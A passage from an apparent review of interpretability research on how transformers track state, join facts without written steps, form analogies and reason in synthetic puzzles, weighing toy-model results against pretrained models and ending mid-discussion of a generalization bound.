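Most of the detailed analysis used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model pretrained on varied text. Li and colleagues trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements, drawn from a million examples, with either three or five objects. It learned to handle sequences close to that length, which is evidence against the sequential algorithm because 12 layers are far too few to apply that many rearrangements one after another.

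Each trained model showed either the associative pattern or the parity-associative pattern. Both patterns appeared with three objects and with five, and sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training data showed different patterns. Probing and patching always identified the same pattern in a given model.

In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads attended mainly to odd rearrangements, as expected if the network counts them. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd rearrangements significantly at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than about 6% of lengths. Li and colleagues caution that such signs are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so a model could show all of them and still compute something more complicated.

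Parity-associative models first got the parity right across all 100 positions, then learned the exact order. Associative models improved on both together, usually reached a lower loss sooner, and generalized better to sequences longer than those in training.

### What decided between them

Li and colleagues varied the architecture, the size, the starting weights and the order of the data. Size made little difference. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch.

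Pretraining mattered in Pythia but hardly at all in the other model family. Even in Pythia, it only changed how likely the model was to learn each of two algorithms that networks also learn from random weights. When the task was addition, by contrast, pretraining gave GPT-2 number features that the model trained from scratch lacked.

The shift in Pythia may have little to do with knowing a language. Li and colleagues generated documents from six tokens, one for each rearrangement of three objects, in which certain tokens tended to occur together. They trained randomly initialised models to predict the next token in these documents before training them on the shuffling task, and all of these models learned an associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random tokens had no such effect. Something about learning which tokens occur together seems to be enough, though nobody has shown that real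 text affects Pythia in the same way. The preference is also easy to reverse, since pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity-associative algorithm when they were first trained to predict parity alone.

Pretrained and scratch-trained models match at the level of the algorithm, but most of the evidence for this is behavioural. To compare models across sizes and starting weights, Li and colleagues sorted them by how their accuracy fell with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching results. They had good reason to trust this shortcut, because these error patterns agreed with the internal evidence in the models they had examined closely. They did not match individual heads in one model with heads in another.

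A toy network may also stop after the parity step. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers of about 3 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 100 rearrangements. In a run of five million updates with four objects, accuracy stayed above 75% only for the first nine positions. From the 17th position on, the model got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it picked the exact order only 8.28% of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the 12 orders with that parity.

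Their mathematics explains why models would get stuck at parity. An unordered list of three or more rearrangements, drawn from all possible rearrangements, determines only the parity of the final order. Zhang and Li found that shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed their models' predictions at later positions, as expected if the models were mostly counting. They also trained models on even rearrangements only, where parity gives no information about the final order. With four objects, an unordered list then narrows the 12 possible orders to four. One model found the right group of four 99.96% of the time and the exact order 24.98% of the time.

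Depth may account for some of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Four layers of pairwise merging would cover 16 rearrangements, not 100. But the five-million-update model didn't reach even 16, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What pretrained models do without the training

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on a million shuffling sequences, so their result shows what such models can learn rather than what they already do when given a tracking problem. They acknowledge that their experiments leave open whether models use these mechanisms for other tasks, including following a situation described in ordinary language.

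Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tested both sides of this distinction in November 2026. Their benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a list of assignments to variables and asks for the final values. It has four levels of difficulty:

- **Fixed values:** every assignment repeats the variable's starting value.
- **Overwriting:** assignments replace old values with new ones.
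- **Incrementing:** some assignments add to a variable's current value, wrapping around at a maximum.
- **Swapping:** some assignments exchange two variables by way of a temporary one.

The swapping level is the shuffling task with some overwriting mixed in. Petty and colleagues derive all four versions of a problem from one source, so they have the same number of variables and differ only in the kind of tracking they require.

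The StateBench models had 275 million parameters and were trained from random weights on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers learned fixed values and overwriting at those lengths but never fully learned swapping. Li and colleagues reported a better result, but they trained their models differently. Their models saw one token per rearrangement and received the correct order after each, while StateBench writes every swap as three assignments and gives the values only at the end. Gated DeltaNet models, which are recurrent and carry a running memory from token to token, learned swapping perfectly at the training lengths. Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like the recurrent models.

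Pretrained models without this training did worse than the theory or the results of direct training would suggest. Petty and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter transformer (Olmo-3), a hybrid of the same size and several smaller models, asking each to choose among five possible final states. The 7-billion-parameter models got about 90% on overwriting, but every model was at chance on swapping at every length.

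The hybrids give the clearest comparison. A small hybrid could learn to track swaps when trained on them, but one about 25 times larger, pretrained on general text, couldn't track them at all when simply given the problem. The larger model's failure is therefore not due to its architecture.

The wording of the problems also affected accuracy. Petty and colleagues wrote each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose. On fixed-value problems, small models were close to perfect in the magic-number format, which resembles the long-context test RULER, and close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions. A model that fails the spreadsheet version may be misreading the problem rather than failing to track the values. Misreading one format doesn't explain the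 swapping result, however, because the reported scores are each model's best across the six formats.

The frontier models in the study were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final values instead of choosing from a list. All four did well on fixed values and overwriting, but fell to chance on incrementing and swapping once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These scores measure how far the models can track values, not which algorithm they use. A model that writes out its working may not need either of Li and colleagues' two algorithms.

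*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how open pretrained models, without fine-tuning, directly answer plain English problems about seven boxes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." In CodeLlama-13B, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). Probes on earlier layers also didn't recover the box's earlier contents, as they would have if the model worked through the changes layer by layer. The model seems to gather the relevant objects all at once, after the question appears.

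The model handles removal with a shortcut. It marks the removed object itself, which makes that object a less likely answer for every box. Tang and colleagues reasoned that this should cause mistakes when two boxes hold the same kind of object. If Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, removing the one in Box 0 should also stop the model from reporting the one in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 56% of trials and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in the failed trials, the model reported the missing object about three-quarters of the time.

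Neither the associative nor the parity-associative algorithm would produce that error, since both track where objects are. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models can manage without such tracking because the text names each object as it moves. A shuffle instruction such as "swap the first two" doesn't name the objects, so a model can't find the answer by looking up where an object was last mentioned.

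## Joining two facts without writing the steps down

Some questions need two lookups, the second of which depends on the result of the first. To name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a person recalls that John Lennon performed the song, and then that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. A model that can write a chain of thought writes "John Lennon" and continues from there, but one that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon and then recall his spouse within a single pass through its layers.

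This task has two versions, and their results are easily confused. In the *Imagine* question, both facts have to come from the model's weights. In the other version, the prompt supplies them: "Ann was born in 1987. Ben was born in the same year as Ann. When was Ben born?" Answering this requires only attention heads that get from Ben to Ann and from Ann to 1987, with no knowledge of the world.

The two versions also differ in when a transformer can use a fact. Attention can access the prompt in every layer, but the model can use a fact stored in the weights of layer 5 only at layer 5. If it doesn't find the bridge entity until layer 20, it can no longer use that fact.

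### Two-step inference in a toy reasoner

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 relations, drawn from a list of 200, to other entities chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. A real-world equivalent would be joining "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to get "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The training data contained all the single facts and some of the joined ones. The researchers left 5% of the single facts out of every joined fact in the training data, so the model saw those only on their own.

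The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new questions correctly, even when both facts had appeared in other combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all such questions correctly, a case of grokking. Even after two million steps, it had not learned to join facts it had seen only on their own.

To find out how the trained model answers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for each token. They also swapped activations between inputs to see which ones changed the answer. The input has three tokens, such as *Barack*, *wife* and *born in*. Up to layer 5, the model retrieves the bridge entity, Michelle, at the position of *wife*, and carries the relation forward at the position of *born in*, the last token. From layer 5 to layer 8, it brings Michelle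 to the last position, combines this with *born in*, and retrieves 1964.

The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 throughout grokking, even when the model couldn't yet answer new questions. Swapping that activation hardly affected the answer at first but had a large effect later, a change that a probe alone would have missed. So the model was finding Michelle before it used her in the second lookup, which developed during grokking.

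The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of joined facts to single facts in the training data. A model can fit the data by memorising every fact, single or joined, which at a ratio of 9 means storing about 380,000 facts. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, eventually favours the circuit because it stores less, and the difference in storage grows with the ratio. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was no late jump. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio had no such effect. The long delay therefore came from training data with too few combinations of facts.

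The need for two copies also explains why the model fails on facts that appeared only on their own in training. Suppose "Michelle was born in 1964" was never part of a joined fact. The model can store it in the lower layers and use it to answer direct questions about Michelle, but nothing in training pushes the model to store it again in the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model still found the bridge entity in these cases, so only the second lookup failed. Performance in these cases improved when they made layers share weights, so that a fact learned in one layer was available in another.

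Comparison also needs two facts, but the toy model succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. To decide which of two people is older, the model can look up both ages at the same time, because neither lookup depends on the other. It retrieved both values in its lower layers, one at each person's position, and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

Wang and colleagues also reported that a grokked model scored 99.3% on a harder comparison task, on which GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little or no better than guessing. But the models were tested on different versions of the task. The grokked model had learned the facts in training, while the language models, both long since superseded, had to search for them in a prompt containing thousands of facts.

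### The same order of steps in pretrained models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for a similar pathway in six pretrained Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 82,020 questions like the one about *Imagine*. To see which entity an activation represents, they inserted the activation into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe that entity.

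When the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could recover the bridge entity at the last token of *Imagine* in 46% to 75% of cases, usually from the early layers. They could recover the final answer at the last position of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases, usually from later layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer between layers 13 and 14. Wang and colleagues found the same order in their toy model.

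The explanation for failures is similar too. Biran and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers on these questions than on the ones the model got right. They suspected that by then the computation had passed the layers that held the other fact, so they took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

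These figures are the best case, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some rescues may be due to chance. In Llama-2-13B and Pythia-6.9B, the bridge entity actually appeared slightly earlier on failed questions. Still, re-running early layers and sharing weights between layers both helped, and both give the second lookup access to facts stored in early layers.

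The toy model and these pretrained models therefore use the same algorithm, at least in outline: they find the bridge entity where its description ends, pass it to the last position, and look up the answer there. Interventions support parts of this sequence in both. Nobody has matched the attention heads or MLPs that carry it out between them, and Biran and colleagues expect the pretrained models to have other routes to the answer too.

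One such route is to guess the answer from names that often appear together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can guess the answer without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues instead dropped questions that the model still answered correctly with part of the wording removed. For example, they dropped the question about *Imagine* if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after they removed either *Imagine* or "the performer of".

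An intervention on the bridge entity is more direct evidence. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The newsletter article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* says that the model first identified the state as Texas, then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers tested their graphs by replacing one internal concept with another. When they replaced "antonym" with "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". They report that they could also manipulate the Texas step. A correct answer alone would prove little, because Dallas, Texas and Austin occur together so often in ordinary text. Combined with the intervention, the trace is good evidence that a commercial model uses a bridge entity, though only for a single question.

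### Facts learned by fine-tuning

Invented facts rule out shortcuts, because no earlier text can have mentioned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on such facts. In one pair of facts, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The joined question was where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included both the single facts and the joined question for 450 such pairs, but only the single facts for another 243.

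The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could usually join the 243 unseen pairs when they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss in only two of the models, and in both it was about the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

The toy model would have predicted this failure. The 243 pairs correspond to the 5% of facts that Wang and colleagues kept out of every combination, and their model failed on those too. But if the toy model's explanation were complete, storing the facts about marriages in lower layers and the facts about birthplaces in higher ones should fix the problem. Balesni and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B. They trained only the lower layers on the first kind of fact and only the middle layers on the second, then trained the whole network on joined questions,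 but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding a training objective that pushed an activation at layer 10 towards representing the bridge entity didn't help either.

So where the facts are stored is at most part of the problem. The form of the bridge entity may also matter. When a model learns where Hay was born, the training text contains her name. The joined question doesn't, so the model's lower layers have to produce a representation of Hay, and the layers that hold her birthplace may not respond to it. Balesni and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether this happens.

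The models did much better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. After fine-tuning on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. This fits the explanation from the toy task, since pretraining text presumably mentions Python's creator in combination with many other facts. The models could also join two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt.

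Balesni and colleagues caution that a researcher who saw only the results for fully invented facts would wrongly conclude that language models can't join facts internally. Their study complicates the contrast between toy and pretrained models, because artificial training data produced this misleading failure in models that were already pretrained.

### Frontier models that answer at once

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine real-world facts people rarely connect. An example is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" (86, so the answer is radon). A model has probably learned both facts, but its training data is unlikely to combine them. Greenblatt also designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

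The models had to answer immediately. In one condition, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler that contained no information about the answer.

| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, with filler | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right. Every model was at or near chance when it had to join four facts. Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt rejected any response that came with reasoning, but still saw a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had considerably inflated the scores.

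Opus 4.5's errors came from failing to join the facts without writing the steps down, rather than from a lack of knowledge. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several facts together than at chaining the same number of them. With the problem repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic number of an element and the age at which someone died. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3%. This resembles the toy model's contrast between comparison and composition. A model can do independent lookups in parallel, but it can't do a lookup that depends on an earlier result until it has that result. Only the behaviour of these models can be compared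 with the toy model's, because their weights are private.

The effect of filler is harder to explain if the only problem is that models run out of layers. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. A result computed at layer 20 of one position can affect only layers above 20 at later positions. If the model finds the bridge entity too late for the second lookup, adding 300 numbers can't make it available to an earlier layer. Perhaps the extra positions help the model find the bridge entity at an earlier layer, or let it try several candidates in parallel, and in either case depth isn't the only limit.

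### Facts supplied in the prompt

Joining two facts from the prompt was almost impossible for the 64 models that Allen-Zhu (2025) trained from scratch in *Physics of Language Models*, even though a model doesn't need to have stored such facts in any particular layer. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary web text. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size.

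Each test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of them with a new person born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The prompt is seven short sentences, or about 100 tokens. Allen-Zhu also made longer versions with unrelated Wikipedia text in between.

No model reliably beat guessing, even after a trillion tokens of training. With no background text, every configuration except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of background. A model would score 50% if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, or if it always ruled out one wrong year and guessed between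 the other two.

The models could do the separate lookups. When the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them, all 24 configurations trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99.1% without background text. Allen-Zhu also tried cities, college names, and different wording and answer formats, but two-hop accuracy stayed close to guessing.

This seems to contradict the other studies, because Balesni and colleagues' models could join facts within a prompt, and one of them also had 8 billion parameters. But Balesni and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on two-hop questions, while Allen-Zhu tested base models without worked examples. By Allen-Zhu's account, Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of Balesni and colleagues' models, also trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his models did. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts and repeated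 the problem and the tables in the prompt, it joined two or three facts perfectly and four facts more than 75% of the time. Transformers can therefore do the task, but Allen-Zhu's models learned it poorly from a trillion tokens of web text.

Small transformers readily learn similar tasks when their training data requires it. Allen-Zhu reports that a model with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic multi-hop task. This result shows that the architecture can learn to follow links from examples, but it is little evidence of whether ordinary text contains enough of them. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining.

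### Analogy: training steps in the toy, layers in the language model

An analogy connects things that play the same role in different settings, such as the Sun in the solar system and the nucleus in an atom. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a toy version of this task. The task had 20 entities in two groups of ten, and both groups had the same pattern of labelled relations. A special token, f, meant "the counterpart of". The model learned some pairs of counterparts and had to work out the rest from the entities' roles.

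The model first memorised its training data, then answered new two-hop questions, and later completed new analogies. The two-hop stage probably isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' result. Each group of ten entities has only 90 ordered pairs, and the standard set-up draws their labels from a list of 10,000, so almost every label used in a group belongs to only one pair there. The last label in a two-hop question is therefore nearly enough to identify the answer, and the model doesn't need to find the bridge entity.

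The analogies came with a simple internal pattern. Counterparts moved into matching arrangements in the embedding table, and the model found an entity's counterpart by adding the vector for f to the vector for the entity. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the arrangement with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for entity i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. E therefore adds up the squared distances between counterparts. On the toy task, E fell substantially during training, before the model began to complete new analogies.

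Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar puzzle to the pretrained 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The prompt listed the relations, and the weights stayed fixed. The energy fell across layers rather than across training steps. It dropped in the later layers, about where the logit lens began to favour the right answer. Llama models behaved similarly.

This match is in a readable internal quantity, the second of the five levels. Both graphs show a falling line, but one tracks the weights as they change during training and the other tracks a single prompt through fixed weights, so this isn't a match in the course of training. The tasks also differ, because the toy model had learned the relations during training and stored them in its weights, while Gemma was given them in the prompt. The two-hop results show how much that difference can matter.

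The measurement also does not establish that Gemma adds a vector for "the counterpart of", as the toy does. If every counterpart were exactly one such vector away, the energy would depend only on that vector's length, so it could be high or low. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the toy's mechanism is present in pretrained models, but acknowledge that several of their findings about mechanisms rest mainly on correlations. Disturbing the alignment in Gemma would test whether its answers depend on that alignment. To compare the course of training, researchers would need to measure the energy at successive points in a language model's pretraining and see whether it falls before the model learns to complete analogies.

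## Written reasoning in synthetic puzzles: two studies with opposite conclusions

The toy models in the last section mostly had to answer without writing anything down. Language models given hard problems usually write a chain of thought first, and two research groups have trained transformers from scratch to do the same on synthetic puzzles. One group concluded that its model had learned a real reasoning skill, while the other concluded that chain of thought is a mirage. The general training method doesn't explain the disagreement, because both models learned by imitating correct worked solutions, without reinforcement learning.

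### Word problems generated from a graph

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Allen-Zhu, Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu and Yuanzhi Li studied how a model solves word problems like those in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They couldn't answer this with a pretrained model, because nobody knows how many near-copies of a test problem were in its training data. So they wrote a program that generates problems and trained a model only on those.

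The program starts from a dependency graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that you need the first to calculate the second. Here is the paper's easy example in more natural English. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each film studio also has 12 more school daypacks than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. How many backpacks does Central High have?

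| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio | stated | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio | stated | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 | 7 |
| School daypacks per film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 | 9 |
| All backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 | 16 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a slip in calculation.

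The problem doesn't state the total number of backpacks in a film studio. The model has to count both daypacks and messenger backpacks as backpacks, add them up, and multiply by the number of studios. It also has to ignore two sentences about another school, Riverview High. One of them defines a quantity at Riverview in terms of Central High's backpacks, so it doesn't help with the calculation. The program shuffles the sentences, so their order doesn't indicate the order of the calculation.

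The model was a lightly modified GPT-2 with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. It was trained on solutions that contain only the quantities the question requires, each after the quantities it depends on.

To rule out memorisation, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the model only on problems whose solution templates did not appear in its training data. A template is what remains of a solution once its numbers and names are removed. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for a network of this size to store. A program checked every step of the model's solutions as well as the final answer.

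A model trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved 99.1% of new problems with exactly 15. It also solved 91.8% of problems with 20 operations and 76.8% of those with 23, though both were longer than any it had seen in training. A second model, trained on problems with up to 21 operations, solved 99.4% of those with 21, 94.4% of those with 28 and 82.8% of those with 32.

### What the model works out before it writes

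The correct solutions contained almost no unneeded operations, averaging at most 0.01 per solution on the standard tests. When the researchers kept a problem but replaced its question with a randomly chosen one, the average rose to as much as 0.66.

This is odd because a person would usually start from the question and work backwards on scratch paper to find out what she needs. The model can't do this in writing, since the solutions it imitates go straight to the first useful calculation, so it has to work out in its layers which quantities matter.

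Allen-Zhu and colleagues looked for this with six kinds of probe. One tested the model's activations, after it had read the question, for whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer. Another tested them in the middle of a solution for whether the model could calculate a given quantity next. The researchers could read the full set of necessary quantities from the activations before the model wrote its first step. They could also predict some wrong solutions, because the error was already visible in the activations.

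More surprisingly, a probe at the end of the problem, before any question, showed that the model already represented with good accuracy which quantities depend on which, including pairs that no solution would need. Allen-Zhu and colleagues regard this as the first evidence that a language model can learn useful skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

Depth mattered even though the model could write out its steps. A 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer network with twice as many parameters. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal computation before each written step. This fits the two-hop results, where each lookup that depends on an earlier one needs more layers. A chain of thought therefore doesn't remove the limits on what a model can compute in one pass.

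Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they don't want to overstate how much of this applies to pretrained models. Their only direct comparison is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, make similar errors on these problems. They couldn't probe either model, so the comparison shows only a partial match in behaviour.

### Davis's critique

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, rejected all but one of the study's claims. He first complained that the problems are gibberish. Every sentence has the form "the number of each X's Y equals" some combination of other quantities, and many of the combinations are meaningless. The arithmetic is also unrealistic because it is done modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total.

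GSM8K problems, by contrast, are stories that require common sense. In one, a farmer sells some of her milk, and the reader has to understand that she then has less milk and more money. Allen-Zhu and colleagues deliberately left common sense out of their problems to isolate the logical part of the task. Davis replies that they should then have used plain equations and called them equations. He says he wouldn't have written his critique if they had presented the paper as a study of transformers on systems of arithmetic constraints.

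He also denies that the data are diverse. He argues that the estimated seven billion templates for problems with 15 operations amount to only four or five options per operation, and that almost any sequence of 15 choices would produce numbers of this size. This is a fair criticism of the language, which is monotonous, but it is less fair to the structure, because seven billion is a lower bound and the variety that matters for ruling out memorised solutions is variety in the graphs.

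Davis finds the model's success on the longer problems unimpressive because they differ from the training data only in the number of sentences. That is the only difference, but a model that had learned a separate method for each problem size would have failed, so the result tells us something about what this model learned.

He accepts only one finding, that the model writes the shortest solution. He then argues that the probe result follows from it, because the model couldn't reliably avoid unnecessary steps unless it had worked out the entire solution beforehand. This doesn't quite follow, because to write a useful first step, a model only needs to know that the quantity in that step is necessary. It could check the next quantity when it gets there. So the probes also show that the whole set of necessary quantities is available at the start, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

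Davis has the stronger argument about dependencies between all pairs of quantities. The solutions may not strictly require the model to learn them all, but he points out that it was trained to predict the next token, and dependencies are probably useful for that. The way the program builds its problems supports him. Its graphs have no loops, so if daypacks depend on film studios, no later sentence can define film studios in terms of daypacks. A model that tracks dependencies can therefore better predict the rest of the problem, at least if its training covered the problem text as well as the solutions. Tracking them also helps the model prepare for a question that hasn't come yet.

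Finally, Davis argues that a transformer trained on a few hundred words and half a dozen sentence patterns isn't a language model, and that training data shape a system's abilities at least as much as architecture does. He allows only the inference that if this network can do something, a real language model might be able to do it too. That seems about right. The study is good evidence that the architecture can plan a solution before writing it, but it provides little evidence about how often training on ordinary text leads a model to do so.

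### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, came to the opposite conclusion with a much simpler puzzle. Its two main operations are rotation, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and a shift, which moves the first letter to the end. Asked to rotate APPL and then shift it, the model should write the intermediate result, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN.

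Their basic model was a GPT-2 with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers. That comes to about 68,000 parameters, some 1,500 times fewer than in the word-problem model. It reached 100% on the combinations of operations that it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on combinations that it hadn't:

| Combinations in training | Test combination | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
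| rotate-rotate, rotate-shift, shift-rotate | shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate-shift, shift-rotate, shift-shift | rotate-rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate-shift | shift-rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift-rotate | rotate-shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model gets the intermediate step right and then applies the wrong second operation. Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure when they asked a model trained only on rotate-shift to rotate HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again. The model correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted it instead of rotating it again and answered HFCU.

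The last two rows have the same cause, although they look like the reverse. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. A model trained only to rotate first will rotate first when told to shift first, write the wrong intermediate step, and still arrive at the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversing the string, so that order did matter, models trained on one order got both the intermediate step and the answer wrong on the other.

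These failures are striking, and the written steps can't be trusted to describe the instructed operation. But in the first row's training data, every problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a model could ignore the second instruction after a shift and still make no mistakes in training. The same is true of the second row, where a shift followed every initial rotation. A person would assume that an instruction keeps its meaning in a new position, but these examples don't require a network to treat it that way.

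The length tests have a similar problem. A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. Given IGLLQ to rotate and shift, it answered with the four letters TYYV instead of TYYDV. The rule "always answer with four letters" fits its training set perfectly. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that the model was exposed to a range of lengths, it did better on new lengths. The failure is therefore at least partly an artefact of narrow training data.

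Results for the number of operations followed the same pattern. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed, and adding more one-step problems to the training data raised one-step accuracy but lowered two-step accuracy. New arrangements of familiar letters, and letters that had never appeared in a training query, also reduced exact matches to zero.

The format tests inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query. Accuracy fell as noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. But some of these edits change the question. Deleting a letter from a four-letter string leaves a three-letter string, which repeats the length test, and it isn't obvious what the correct answer is when a meaningless token sits in the middle of the string.

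The model failed on new combinations, but it quickly learned to handle them when they made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that expands the range of data the model has seen without giving it any general ability. It is equally plausible that the model could already perform both operations and needed only a few examples to learn that the second instruction matters. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because two operations allow only four two-step combinations, and once the model has trained on the missing one, there is no unseen combination left to test.

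Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that it reproduces patterns from training rather than performing logical inference. They kept this conclusion in the version published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026.

### A bound that points the wrong way

The paper also offers a theorem as the foundation for its view. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

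$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the average error on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on a single answer. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no problem can occur in both.

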